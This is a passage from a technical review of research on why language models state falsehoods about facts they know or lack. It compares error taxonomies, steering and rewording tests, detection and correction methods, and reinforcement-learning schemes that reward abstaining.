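The researchers sorted about 24,000 questions from TriviaQA and 23,000 from Natural Questions separately for three base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Given three worked examples, each model answered every question six times, once with the most probable tokens and five times with some randomness. If a model never answered a question correctly, its errors on that question count as HK-. On TriviaQA, the models were right all six times on about 66% of questions and never right on about 30%. On Natural Questions, the figures were about 32% and 63%, so in both datasets the models gave a mix of right and wrong answers to few questions.

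HK+ errors come from the questions that a model always got right. The researchers asked these again after one of four kinds of introduction:

- an instruction to be accurate ("truthful"),
- a request in the voice of a character, such as a grandmother or a bartender ("persona"),
- a story, with deliberate spelling mistakes, about a student named Bob who only needs to pass a test ("Alice-Bob"),
- an ordinary request for help or a carefully written instruction ("realistic").

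The table gives the share of these questions that the models now got wrong, from the lowest of the three models to the highest.

| Introduction | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice-Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

The kind of introduction made little difference. A story likely to elicit poor answers produced only slightly more errors than an instruction to be accurate, so many of the errors may come from something common to all four conditions. One candidate is the number of worked examples, since the researchers used three when they sorted the questions but only one when they tested the introductions. A run with one example and no introduction would separate the effect of using fewer examples from the effect of adding an introduction.

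Requiring answers to match the reference exactly may also inflate the rates. In a manual check of 40 apparent errors, only one answer was essentially correct. But deliberately harsh filters for synonyms and near matches, used later in the study, removed 10–45% of the apparent HK+ errors. Even if the true rates are half those in the table, a model that answers a question correctly six times out of six can still get it wrong in a slightly different setting.

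### Testing the split with steering

To check that HK+ and HK- errors really differ, the researchers tried to correct both by steering. They calculated the steering vector from hidden states at the last token of each answer:

$$v = \bar{f} - \bar{e}$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average state for correct answers and $\bar{e}$ the average for errors. They applied this to the 48 attention heads that best separated errors from correct answers, with the strength $\alpha$ set to 5. If one of the numbers in a state averages 0.3 for correct answers and 0.1 for errors, steering raises it by 1.0 on every question.

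Steering adds the same vector for every question, so the vector can't contain the name of Greenland's national animal. If steering produces the right answer, the model either had that answer in its weights or made a lucky guess. Steering should therefore correct HK+ errors more often than HK- errors, as it did on TriviaQA. The ranges below cover the four kinds of introduction.

| Model | HK+ errors corrected | HK- errors corrected |
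|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 18–21% | 5–7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13–17% | 5–7% |
| Mistral 7B | 14–19% | 6–7% |

Steering against HK+ errors also left at least 95% of correct answers intact. Results varied more on Natural Questions. Steering corrected 23% of HK+ errors and 5% of HK- errors for Mistral with realistic introductions, but only 7% and 5% for Gemma with the Alice-Bob story.

This is decent evidence for the split, but a weaker explanation also fits. The right answer to an HK+ question is presumably a close second, since the model gives it in other contexts, so almost any disturbance might make it the top answer again. Trying random vectors of the same length would test this. The researchers also calculated a separate vector for each type of error, so the HK- vector may just have been worse.

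Steering failed to correct about four in five HK+ errors, even though the model could answer all of those questions. The low correction rate for HK- errors is therefore poor evidence that those facts are missing from the weights. Many HK- errors could be recall failures, since six attempts in a single format can't rule that out.

The modest effect also counts against the idea that HK+ errors happen because a general tendency towards truth has weakened, since restoring that tendency should have corrected most of them. Stronger steering corrected more errors. In a tuning run on Llama, steering the MLPs corrected 32% of HK+ errors and 2% of HK- errors, but it also made about 15% of correct answers wrong. Most HK+ errors may have causes specific to the question, such as a particular competing answer, which a single vector can't address.

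HK+ errors nevertheless seem to have something in common, since probes transferred well between kinds of introduction that caused errors on partly different questions. The Jaccard index for the overlap between two kinds was 0.29 to 0.47, which means 45 to 64 shared questions for two sets of 100 errors. The overlap between models was lower, at 0.09 to 0.16. Questions shared between kinds of introduction could explain some of the transfer, unless they were kept out of the test sets, but they can't explain all of it. As with H-Neurons, though, a shared sign of error doesn't necessarily mean a shared cause.

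### Errors the model makes with confidence

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that the model is often confident when it makes HK+ errors, which suggests that not all of these errors are close contests. They produced the errors with the Alice-Bob story and with a request from a child working on a school project. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer's first token, as the gap in probability between the two most probable first tokens, and as semantic entropy (low entropy means high confidence).

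To decide what counts as confident, they chose the threshold that best separates errors from correct answers:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \left( E_{>t} + C_{<t} \right)$$

where $E_{>t}$ is the number of errors with confidence above $t$ and $C_{<t}$ is the number of correct answers below it. Suppose that a threshold of 0.5 leaves 20 of 100 errors above it and 30 of 100 correct answers below it, for a total of 50 misplaced answers. Raising it to 0.7 might leave only 12 errors above but 45 correct answers below, for a total of 57, so 0.5 is better.

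Between 10% and 40% of HK+ errors were above the confidence threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. An error can count as "confident" at a fairly low probability. For Mistral 7B in one test, the threshold was 0.5, and about 20% of errors exceeded it. In the instruction-tuned version, though, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B was about as confident in its errors as the 9B version, or slightly more so.

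Confident errors also tended to recur on the same questions. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the sets of confident errors under the two introductions had a Jaccard overlap of 28%, compared with 5% for random sets of the same size drawn from its HK+ errors. The overlap was greater than chance in every comparison across six models, but never exceeded 37%. Simhi and colleagues conclude that these errors are a distinct group, not noise. Part of the overlap might instead come from the questions, because some have an obvious wrong answer that models give confidently under either introduction.

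Filters that make a model abstain when it is uncertain miss many of these errors. This is partly true by definition, because the group includes only confident errors, but the filters also missed many when they measured confidence differently from the definition. In *HACK*, probes on hidden states caught more of the confident errors than such filters did, so hidden states can evidently contain signs of an error even when the model's output is confident.

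### Errors that follow from an earlier error

Neither study explains why a model gives a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. One possible cause is the pressure to continue the text fluently, which sometimes comes from the model's own earlier mistake.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 can support an answer with a false claim, then reject that claim when asked about it separately. They used yes-or-no questions that a model can't reliably answer in a single step. Both models began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. For example, GPT-4 answered that a senator for New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. In a separate conversation, it correctly stated that Hale had gone to Bowdoin. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false supporting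 claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

The models had apparently made up these claims to fit an answer they had already given. The percentages may be too high, because every claim that Zhang and colleagues asked the models to check was false, so a model inclined to say "no" would have done well. Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the errors on senators and greatly reduced those on prime numbers and flight connections. Only the senator questions required the models to recall facts, and the rest of the test was about reasoning.

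A newer experiment, reported in *From Architecture to Output*, tests whether an early mistake also keeps a model from stating facts it knows in ordinary factual answers. The researchers collected 111 answers to SimpleQA questions from three instruction-tuned models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters. In each answer, the model stated a wrong fact and then added a claim that built on it. The researchers replaced the first wrong fact and had the model continue from there.

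Replacing the first mistake with the right fact reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%. But replacing it with a different wrong fact worked just as well. On the 97 items where the model continued after both replacements, 45% of answers had a later error after the right fact and 39% after the wrong one. When asked the question afresh, the models gave the right answer in only two of the 111 cases, so their first mistake had not displaced an answer they could readily give.

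Some of the improvement probably came from how the researchers chose the answers. They picked ones in which the model had elaborated, so a new continuation would tend to contain fewer errors whatever fact it started from. The experiment also provides little evidence about facts that a model can recall, because SimpleQA's questions are hard for models.

In longer answers, errors come in runs. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked each claim in long responses and compared the risk of an unsupported claim after an unsupported one with the risk after a supported one:

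$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{P(\text{unsupported} \mid \text{previous unsupported})}{P(\text{unsupported} \mid \text{previous supported})}$$

In a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. This ratio rose to 1.71 in a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. In the larger model, about 29% of the claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, which implies about 50% of those that followed an unsupported one.

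Runs of errors don't prove that one error causes the next, because a response may simply reach a topic that the model has learned little about. Chakrabarti limited some comparisons to responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims, but one paragraph of a biography can still be harder than another. A causal test used a larger model, the oracle, to score every candidate token. For each token $x$, the disagreement is

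$$\delta(x) = \log p_{\text{model}}(x) - \log p_{\text{oracle}}(x)$$

At points of high disagreement, the method made tokens less likely if their $\delta$ was far from the average, while keeping the average unchanged. The best setting for each model removed 35–74% of later unsupported claims. But the oracle gives the smaller model information about each token, so the improvement may come from the oracle's knowledge. Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper limit on what such a method could achieve rather than a practical fix.

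The paper's claim that larger models are less reliable also needs qualification. On one benchmark, the share of supported claims rose from 37% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% for the largest. The largest model's error rate more than doubled over the course of a response, from 11% to roughly 28%, but it remained far below the smallest model's starting rate of 63%.

Semantic entropy was about 30% lower for errors that followed another error than for the first error in a series. A false premise apparently narrows what can plausibly come next, so the model's answers vary less as it builds on the mistake. Detectors that look for variation between answers will tend to miss these later errors.

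### Associations from irrelevant text

A sentence in the prompt can cause a wrong answer even if, unlike a false premise, it has nothing to do with the question. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stochastic Chameleons*. Llama 3 8B correctly completed "The original language of *A Secret* was" with "French", but answered "Japanese" after a sentence saying that Honda makes the Honda Civic.

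They combined 27,600 such prompts with up to 3,900 unrelated sentences each. Accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but 38% of Llama's answers changed. Many of these changes may have been from one wrong answer to another. The published totals imply that an irrelevant sentence replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 4% to 21% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues examined 500 candidate answers that appeared among the model's top three only after the extra sentence was added. Of these, 71% both belonged to the right category and drew on something in that sentence. "Japanese" is a language, as the question requires, and Honda is a Japanese company.

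The researchers then followed the computation through Llama's layers. At the final token, the general category ("languages") appeared first, and specific candidate answers grew stronger in the middle layers. Information about the subject of the question began to reach the final token around layer 8, and information from the irrelevant sentence from about layer 17. Both routes were active whichever answer the model gave, and the stronger one determined the output.

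Blocking attention to the irrelevant sentence at layers 17 and 24 switched 465 of 1,000 answers back to a candidate based on the question. Where the model had answered from the question, blocking attention to the question's subject switched 225 of 1,000 answers to a candidate based on the irrelevant sentence. Blocking two random layers changed the average probabilities much less. This is good causal evidence that a stray association can override recall. The irrelevant sentence supplied the top answer about 24% of the time in Llama 3 70B and 25% in the 8B version, so the problem is not confined to small models. All of these were base models, though, and an assistant trained to ignore irrelevant text might do better.

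How easily context overrides what a model learned in training also depends on the fact. In another experiment, *From Architecture to Output* planted false statements in a text and asked about them. Models with attention repeated the falsehoods almost every time, even on facts they had answered correctly without the text. This isn't clearly a failure, because the worked examples in the prompt called for answers from the text. The attention-free Mamba models repeated the falsehoods less often, especially when asked who wrote a famous book or what a chemical element's symbol is. Those answers are strongly associated with their subjects in training text, which may make them harder to override.

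### Choosing wrongly between two familiar names

Stray sentences are an artificial source of competition. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked for competition within the question and used more recent models. Each of their 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one out. The model has to choose between the two names. Separate questions test whether it can recall the deciding fact about each person.

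Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. In six of the eight model settings, more than half of the errors came on questions where the model got both facts right separately. When the researchers put profiles of both scientists in the prompt, six settings made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could therefore do the comparison, but often failed to use the right facts in it.

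With high thinking, GPT-5.2 was much less likely to choose wrongly when it got both facts right. It got both right on 87% of questions and chose wrongly on 6% of those, compared with 37% of the rest. Errors despite knowledge made up 53% of its total errors mainly because it got both facts right so often. As with associated errors, this share should grow as models learn more.

Hu and colleagues explain the errors by the frequency of associations in training text. Under their assumptions,

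$$\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_r} \cdot \frac{c_s}{c_r}$$

where $\pi_s$ and $\pi_r$ are the frequencies of a misleading shortcut and of the relevant association, and $c_s$ and $c_r$ are how strongly each favours its own answer. For example, a description might say that a physicist did *not* formulate special relativity, which points to Enrico Fermi over Albert Einstein. Texts link relativity with Einstein so often that a model may choose Einstein anyway.

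The derivation assumes that the details of the prompt don't shift the balance between the two associations, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The researchers also couldn't measure the frequencies, because the developers don't publish their training data. Their one indirect test went against the simplest version of the idea, that models merely favour famous names. If that were so, models would err more when the wrong scientist is the more famous one, but they erred less in all eight settings. Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts link a name to a particular award, post or field. That is plausible but untested, and they describe their evidence as behavioural, not mechanistic.

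These errors were also hard to detect. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, detectors based on uncertainty had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.58, and detectors based on hidden states had 0.57 to 0.66. A checker that could compare the answer with both scientists' profiles reached 0.99.

### Is fluent completion a mechanism of its own?

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) treats snowballing, misleading context and even the reversal curse as one phenomenon. In its account, each arises from learned associations between word sequences and their possible continuations, and a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the association with an error. But the same associations also produce correct answers. The pressure to continue fluently would count as a separate cause of error only if it did something that doesn't also happen when the model is right.

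One way to find out is to relieve the pressure to commit to a name at once and see which errors disappear. Letting the model think first does this to some extent. Hu and colleagues' results on the scientist questions let us compare cases where the model knew both facts with cases where it didn't. Each cell gives the error rate with less thinking and then with more (for DeepSeek, without and with reasoning).

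| Model | Both facts known | Not both known |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% → 2.6% | 39.7% → 28.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 6.0% | 41.3% → 27.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.9% → 6.3% | 34.5% → 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0% → 2.6% | 19.1% → 27.3% |

For Claude and DeepSeek, thinking removed more than four fifths of the errors when the models knew the facts, but only about a third or less when they didn't. GPT-5.2 and Gemini already made few errors, and their results barely changed on facts they knew. Thinking also helped models recall more facts, so the two groups don't contain exactly the same questions before and after. Still, if pressure to answer immediately caused errors by itself, thinking should have removed a similar share in both groups. The pressure seems instead to expose other weaknesses, so that a model says something false when it lacks a fact, or gives a strongly associated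 wrong answer before it can correct it.

The demand for an answer works in the same way. Nearly all the experiments here left little room to abstain. The worked examples in *HACK* always gave an answer, Cheng and colleagues used unfinished sentences, and Hu and colleagues offered two names. But a model can still guess when it has room to abstain. DeepSeek-V3 had that room in a test by Kalai and colleagues, and it gave three wrong birthdays for Kalai. When a model can answer the question, a correct answer is also better than abstaining.

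Crowding-out is more plausibly a mechanism, in the sense of a pathway, than fluency is. Blocking the pathway from the Honda sentence changes the answer, and no one has shown a similar effect for fluency in general. But the pathway works the same way as ordinary recall, with attention carrying a real association to the final token. Crowding-out closely resembles the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues described, except that the association comes from elsewhere in the prompt and not from the subject of the question.

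It is unclear whether HK+ errors belong here too. An instruction to be accurate has no obvious link to Arctic foxes, so it can't have supplied the wrong answer in the way that Honda supplied "Japanese". Both animals live in Greenland, so both were presumably candidates from the start, and the instruction somehow changed which one the model chose. Repeating the attention-blocking experiment on HK+ errors would show whether the instruction weakened the right answer, strengthened the wrong one, or merely had a small effect on two answers that were already almost equally likely.

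## Trials of fixes, sorted by type of error

If errors differ in kind, a fix that works on one kind should fail on another. Kim and colleagues tested this directly, after an audit showing that researchers rarely ask the question. In the audit, 35% of papers define a hallucination as a confident error, 40% as any false statement, 21% as output that doesn't match a source, and 4% as output that contradicts itself. Few of the authors they surveyed had separated hallucinations from expressions of doubt in their own work, though nearly all thought researchers should.

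Papers also tend to recommend adding knowledge before checking whether the model already has it. By the audit's classification, 48 of the 91 conclude that fixing errors at least partly requires outside knowledge or retraining, and 41 of those never tested whether rewording the prompt would help. Rewording wasn't relevant to all of them, since some were about summarising or translation. Still, 79% of the surveyed authors chose the difference between lacking a fact and misapplying one as an important way to classify errors, making it the most popular choice.

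### The rewording test

The test starts with a question that a model gets wrong. Kim and colleagues asked it again in up to 30 paraphrases, with three instructions that all demand a short answer and five settings for how the software picks tokens. That makes up to 450 combinations, and the results determine the label:

- a semantic illusion, if at least one combination gives the right answer,
- expressed uncertainty, if none does but the model voices doubt in at least one,
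- a confabulation, if every answer is wrong and none voices doubt.

"Confident" here means only that the answer contains no expression of doubt. The model may have given it a low probability, so these errors are not the same as the high-probability ones that Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues studied.

A paraphrase could correct an error by giving the answer away. To check this, the researchers measured how much each paraphrase changed the probability of the right answer:

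$$\Delta I = \log P(A \mid V) - \log P(A \mid Q)$$

where $A$ is the right answer, $Q$ the original question and $V$ the paraphrase. If a paraphrase raised the probability from 2% to 4%, $\Delta I$ would be about 0.69. The values centred near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so the paraphrases gave no general hint, although a particular one could still favour the right answer.

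An error counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly under even one paraphrase, so adding paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. About 18–24% of confabulations changed label as the set of paraphrases grew. The share of confabulations is therefore an upper limit on the share of facts that the model gets wrong under every possible wording.

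Luck also produces some semantic illusions. A model with a 1% chance of guessing the answer on each of 30 independent attempts would succeed at least once 26% of the time. Most semantic illusions had more than one success. In the median case, Gemma answered about five of 30 rewordings correctly and Llama about four. The weakest cases may still be guesses.

A fourth instruction, to say "I don't know" if uncertain, changed the labels a lot. The table gives the shares with ten paraphrases.

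| Instructions used for sorting | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that demand an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| The same three and the invitation to express doubt | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Nearly nine tenths of the confabulations disappeared, so on most of these questions the model would express doubt at least once if the prompt allowed it. This fits the view that many confident errors come from a policy of answering instead of expressing doubt. The share of each error type may not match the natural mix, because Kim and colleagues built the question set to cover every category.

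Expressed uncertainty is the weakest of the three labels. It applies to the question rather than the reply, so an unhedged false answer to the original prompt gets this label if the model says "I don't know" under another instruction. Kim and colleagues don't count such a case as a hallucination, but a user who saw only the original reply had no warning.

### Fourteen methods on two models

Kim and colleagues then tried 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Seven of the methods rely on some measure of uncertainty. Their averages below use labels from the three instructions that demand an answer.

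| | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Detected errors corrected | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0% |

The methods detected confabulations and semantic illusions about equally well but corrected almost none of the confabulations. Their overall success therefore depends on the mix of errors. If type $k$ makes up a share $s_k$ of the errors, with a miss rate $m_k$ and a correction rate $r_k$, then

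$$\text{share of errors repaired} = \sum_k s_k\,(1-m_k)\,r_k$$

Given 1,000 errors, of which 360 are confabulations and 620 are semantic illusions, the methods would detect about 237 of the confabulations and 399 of the semantic illusions. They would correct about 9 confabulations and 118 semantic illusions, which is roughly 13% of all errors. About 93% of the corrected errors would be semantic illusions. If the shares of the two types were swapped, the same methods would correct only about 8% of all errors, so they would look about a third less effective on a benchmark with that mix.

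This calculation is only illustrative because it multiplies averages. A method that misses few errors may be bad at correcting them, and miss rates varied widely between methods, with standard deviations of about 25 percentage points. The trial's measures also don't count the correct answers that a method flags as errors or makes wrong, and those mistakes matter as much to a user.

Confabulations were harder to detect when they persisted after the model was invited to express doubt. The uncertainty-based methods missed 50.4% of these and 35.9% of semantic illusions. The same methods gave their highest average scores to questions in the expressed-uncertainty group. A detector could therefore do well on a benchmark mostly by finding questions on which the model would express doubt if invited, while missing half of the persistent confabulations.

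The best signal also differed by type of error. Among uncertainty-based methods, those that read hidden states detected confabulations best, and those that rely on doubt in the model's wording detected them worst. Methods that compare several answers corrected the most semantic illusions. That result is almost guaranteed, because semantic illusions are defined by inconsistent answers.

### Is the result circular?

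The result could be partly circular because rewording defines the labels. Kim and colleagues reply that they used the rewordings only to label questions. The methods received only the original prompt, and the gap also appeared for methods that use no paraphrasing, such as those that contrast a model's layers or read its attention heads.

The reply shows that the labels predict something beyond the test that produced them, but not that the errors have two mechanisms. Questions might differ only in how likely the model is to answer them correctly, with no sharp boundary between types. Those with a 15% chance of a correct answer would then mostly be labeled semantic illusions, and those with almost no chance would mostly be labeled confabulations. Anything that disturbed the output would correct more of the semantic illusions. The same explanation could account for the steering results in *HACK*.

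The correction rate of 29.5% should also be compared with the rate from one random rewording per question, rather than with zero, to show how much the methods add. A random rewording would correct the median semantic illusion 13–17% of the time, and the average over all such illusions could be higher.

### Why outside knowledge corrected few confabulations

If the model lacks a fact, a method that supplies facts should help. The three of the 14 methods that bring in outside knowledge were the only group to correct a meaningful share of confabulations, about 20%, but they corrected a larger share of semantic illusions.

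The label "external knowledge" covers three different methods. One passes evidence from a larger model to a smaller one, though the larger model may also lack the obscure facts that SimpleQA tests. Another comes from a study of knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to insert a fact. The third comes from work on responses that fail to address part of a user's request, and it isn't clear that this method supplies missing facts.

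To correct an error, a method must supply the right fact and the model must use it. If the method supplied the fact 25% of the time and the model then used it 80% of the time, 20% of errors would be corrected. Using the fact is probably the easier part. The models Hu and colleagues tested rarely erred once the prompt contained profiles of both scientists, although those models were newer and had only two names to choose from. Kim and colleagues also suspect that the methods often failed to provide the missing knowledge.

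Outside text can help with semantic illusions even when it omits the answer, because related facts can prompt recall, as Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues found in their experiments on thinking. That may be why these methods did better on errors that didn't strictly need them. They also detected all three types at similar rates, so they used outside knowledge on many questions that a method without it might have corrected. A trial of ordinary web search could separate the effect of supplying the answer from that of prompting recall by recording whether the retrieved pages contained the answer and scoring each type of error separately.

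Methods that change only the model's internal processing corrected a few confabulations. Some of those facts may be stored in the weights but not retrievable by any prompt in the test. However, one of these methods, NoVo, ranks a list of candidate answers, so the presence of the right answer in the list may explain its corrections.

### Training that rewards abstention

Other recent trials try to get models to abstain instead of answering wrongly. A common approach is reinforcement learning that uses Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule as the reward, with a fixed penalty for wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each penalty gives only one balance between how many questions the model answers and how often those answers are right.

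Real training doesn't follow the ideal rule closely. *TruthRL* (2025) found that rewarding only right answers soon drove abstention to nearly zero, and that a penalty of 1 for errors preserved it. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, tested both rewards again and found that the penalty could make a model abstain far too much. (Cheng Gao also led the work on H-Neurons.)

This happens because the training samples a group of replies to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. Suppose one reply is right, one abstains and two are wrong. With a penalty of 1 for errors, the scores are 1, 0, −1 and −1, and the average is −0.25. The abstention is above average, so the training strengthens it, even though the model also gave a right answer. Early in training, groups with only errors and abstentions are also common, and in these the abstentions always score above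 average. In one run, the model ended up abstaining on every question.

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, bases the reward for an abstention on the other replies in the group. If any reply is right, an abstention scores −1, the same as an error. In the example, the average becomes −0.5 and training makes the model less likely to abstain. If no reply is right, an abstention scores 1. KARL therefore sorts questions by something like the test for semantic illusions, but uses repeated attempts at one wording instead of paraphrases. In a first stage, it rewards only right answers on half of the questions, so that the model learns to answer before it learns to abstain.

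The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, which also supplied the training questions. The last two columns subtract one or three points for each error.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt allows abstaining | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the right answers | 40.0% | 0% | 60.0% | −20.0 | −140.0 |
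| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" on uncertain questions | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 6.4 | −30.4 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Reward with a penalty of 1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL scores best with a penalty of 1, even against the model whose reward used that penalty. The more cautious model scores best with a penalty of 3, and the model that never abstains scores best with no penalty.

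Gao and colleagues describe KARL as reducing errors "without sacrificing accuracy", which is true relative to the untrained model: KARL gave 4 points more right answers and 38.6 points fewer wrong ones. Compared with the model rewarded only for right answers, KARL gave 27 points fewer wrong answers but also 13.6 points fewer right ones. In net terms, about a third of its abstentions replaced answers that would have been right. The second stage of training alone lowered wrong answers by 14.7 points and right answers by 7.9 points.

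The pattern broadly held on other questions. On the biomedical questions of BioASQ, the penalty of 1 lowered Llama's share of right answers by 16.8 points, while KARL raised it by 1.9 points and reduced errors from 43.9% to 9.5%. With the penalty of 1, Qwen2.5 7B answered only 11.9% of Natural Questions correctly and abstained on 83%. KARL raised its right answers from 23.0% to 26.3% and reduced its wrong answers from 44.5% to 24.2%.

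Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows. When Gao and colleagues rewarded right answers on every question in the first stage, abstentions vanished and the second stage did not restore them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure on open-ended questions, where the original models said "I don't know" too rarely for the reward to reinforce it. On multiple-choice medical questions, a reward of 0.3 for abstaining made the 2-billion-parameter Granite model abstain every time. The same reward cut a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's errors from 32.5% to 10.3%, with 41% abstentions and about 49% right answers.

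Retrieval can also help during training, without supplying facts when the model answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses retrieved documents to check the model's claims and set its reward. A correct answer or an open admission of uncertainty scores 1, and an error scores 0. A model could get full marks by admitting uncertainty about everything, so the method also penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

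On PopQA, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while the total number of right answers fell by less than 15%. If the model had previously tried every question, these figures imply that it still answered about half of them and that its errors fell from 78% of all questions to around 30%. This trade-off is good for many uses, but the model didn't learn about the people or things in the questions it left unanswered.

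An agent can also combine search with abstention. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a reward for agents that look things up. The agent gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $1-p$ for abstaining, where $p$ is its estimated chance of success on that question. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward when $p$ is above one half. The method also raises the reward for abstaining if the agent abstains too rarely overall, and lowers it if the agent abstains too often.

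Models that abstain more often don't necessarily state their confidence more accurately when they do answer. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models on 3,000 questions about invented entities, recent events, obscure facts and values missing from a document. They found no reliable link between how often a model abstained or hedged and how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy when it answered. Fourteen models are too few to rule out a link, but developers should measure the two separately.

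### Which fixes supply facts

Retrieval, knowledge editing and further training on new text can give a model facts it lacks. Rewording, steering and thinking depend mainly on what the weights already contain, though a model can sometimes work out an answer from other facts by thinking. Abstention training replaces false answers with no answer, and doesn't add to what the model can answer.

One result in the KARL table is harder to classify. Rewarding right answers raised Llama's accuracy from 38.7% to 56.3%, although the model was never shown the answers and the reward could only reinforce those it had produced itself. Fine-tuning on the right answers to the same pool of questions raised accuracy to only 40.0%. A plausible explanation is that the reward gave the model practice at recalling stored facts. The model may also have become used to the style of the questions, but it gained 10 points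 on BioASQ too, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gain. If the gain does come from recall, better training could correct many of the errors that a developer might otherwise handle by having the model abstain.

Abstention training also affects some types of error more than others. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse, it learned to decline most questions that led to unassociated errors but few that led to associated ones. The other abstention trials don't report results by type. Associated errors may well make up a larger share of their errors after training than before, but checking this would require applying the attention-blocking test to the trained models.

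### Do the labels pick out the same errors?

The four main classifications partly overlap. None of the studies applied the others' tests to its own questions, so the overlap can only be inferred from the definitions. The table applies three of the classifications to hypothetical cases in which thinking doesn't help the model.

| What the model does | *HACK* | Calderon and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
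|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers the plain question correctly, errs after an added instruction | HK+ | Known, if it also passes all four recall questions | Semantic illusion |
| Errs on the plain question, right on 4 of 30 rewordings and with the source passage | Probably HK- | Recall failure | Semantic illusion |
| Errs on every rewording, right with the source passage | HK- | Recall failure | Confabulation |
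| Errs on every rewording and with the source passage | HK- | Encoding failure | Confabulation |

An HK+ error is essentially a semantic illusion, if the prompt with the added instruction counts as the original. But most semantic illusions are not HK+ errors. HK+ requires the model to answer the plain question correctly six times out of six, whereas for the median semantic illusion it answers only about one rewording in six to eight correctly. Many semantic illusions would count as HK- because the model fails all six attempts at a single wording.

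The third row matters most for choosing a fix. Kim and colleagues don't allow added context in their test, so a fact that the model can reproduce only with the passage counts as a confabulation. Their instructions ask for the answer alone, which rules out step-by-step reasoning. A confabulation may therefore be a recall failure that thinking would correct, and Kim and colleagues describe the knowledge as absent or inaccessible. A developer who took the label as proof of missing knowledge might add retrieval when a longer thinking budget would be enough.

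Recall failure also differs in that it describes a fact rather than an answer. For 40–50% of the facts they didn't know, the larger models that Calderon and colleagues tested failed only on the reverse questions. These models would make no error on an ordinary question about such a fact, asked in the direction that Wikipedia states it.

An associated error can be either a confabulation or a semantic illusion, because Cheang and colleagues' test for association doesn't measure whether the model can produce the right answer. For example, if a model gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, the error is associated. It is a confabulation if the model gives Chicago for every wording of the question, and a semantic illusion if some wording produces Honolulu. Unassociated errors are less likely to be semantic illusions, since they mostly concern obscure people, but this is also untested.

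### Does wording matter or not?

Calderon and colleagues conclude that phrasing is not a factor in whether models recall facts, but Kim and colleagues find that rewording corrects most of the errors in their set. Differences between the models tested can't fully explain this disagreement, because both studies included Gemma 3 12B.

The studies measured different things. Calderon and colleagues compared only overall pass rates for their two styles of question. These rates can be equal even when the result for some facts depends on the wording. For example, if a model gets 70 of 100 facts right in each style, but only 60 are right in both, the wording changes the result for 20 facts.

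Kim and colleagues also searched much harder for a right answer, starting with errors and needing only one success among many attempts. A question answered correctly on 13–17% of rewordings would fail on both of two randomly chosen wordings about 70–75% of the time, and would then look like a consistent failure. Calderon and colleagues' standard was stricter still, because more than half of the gradable answers to each wording had to be right.

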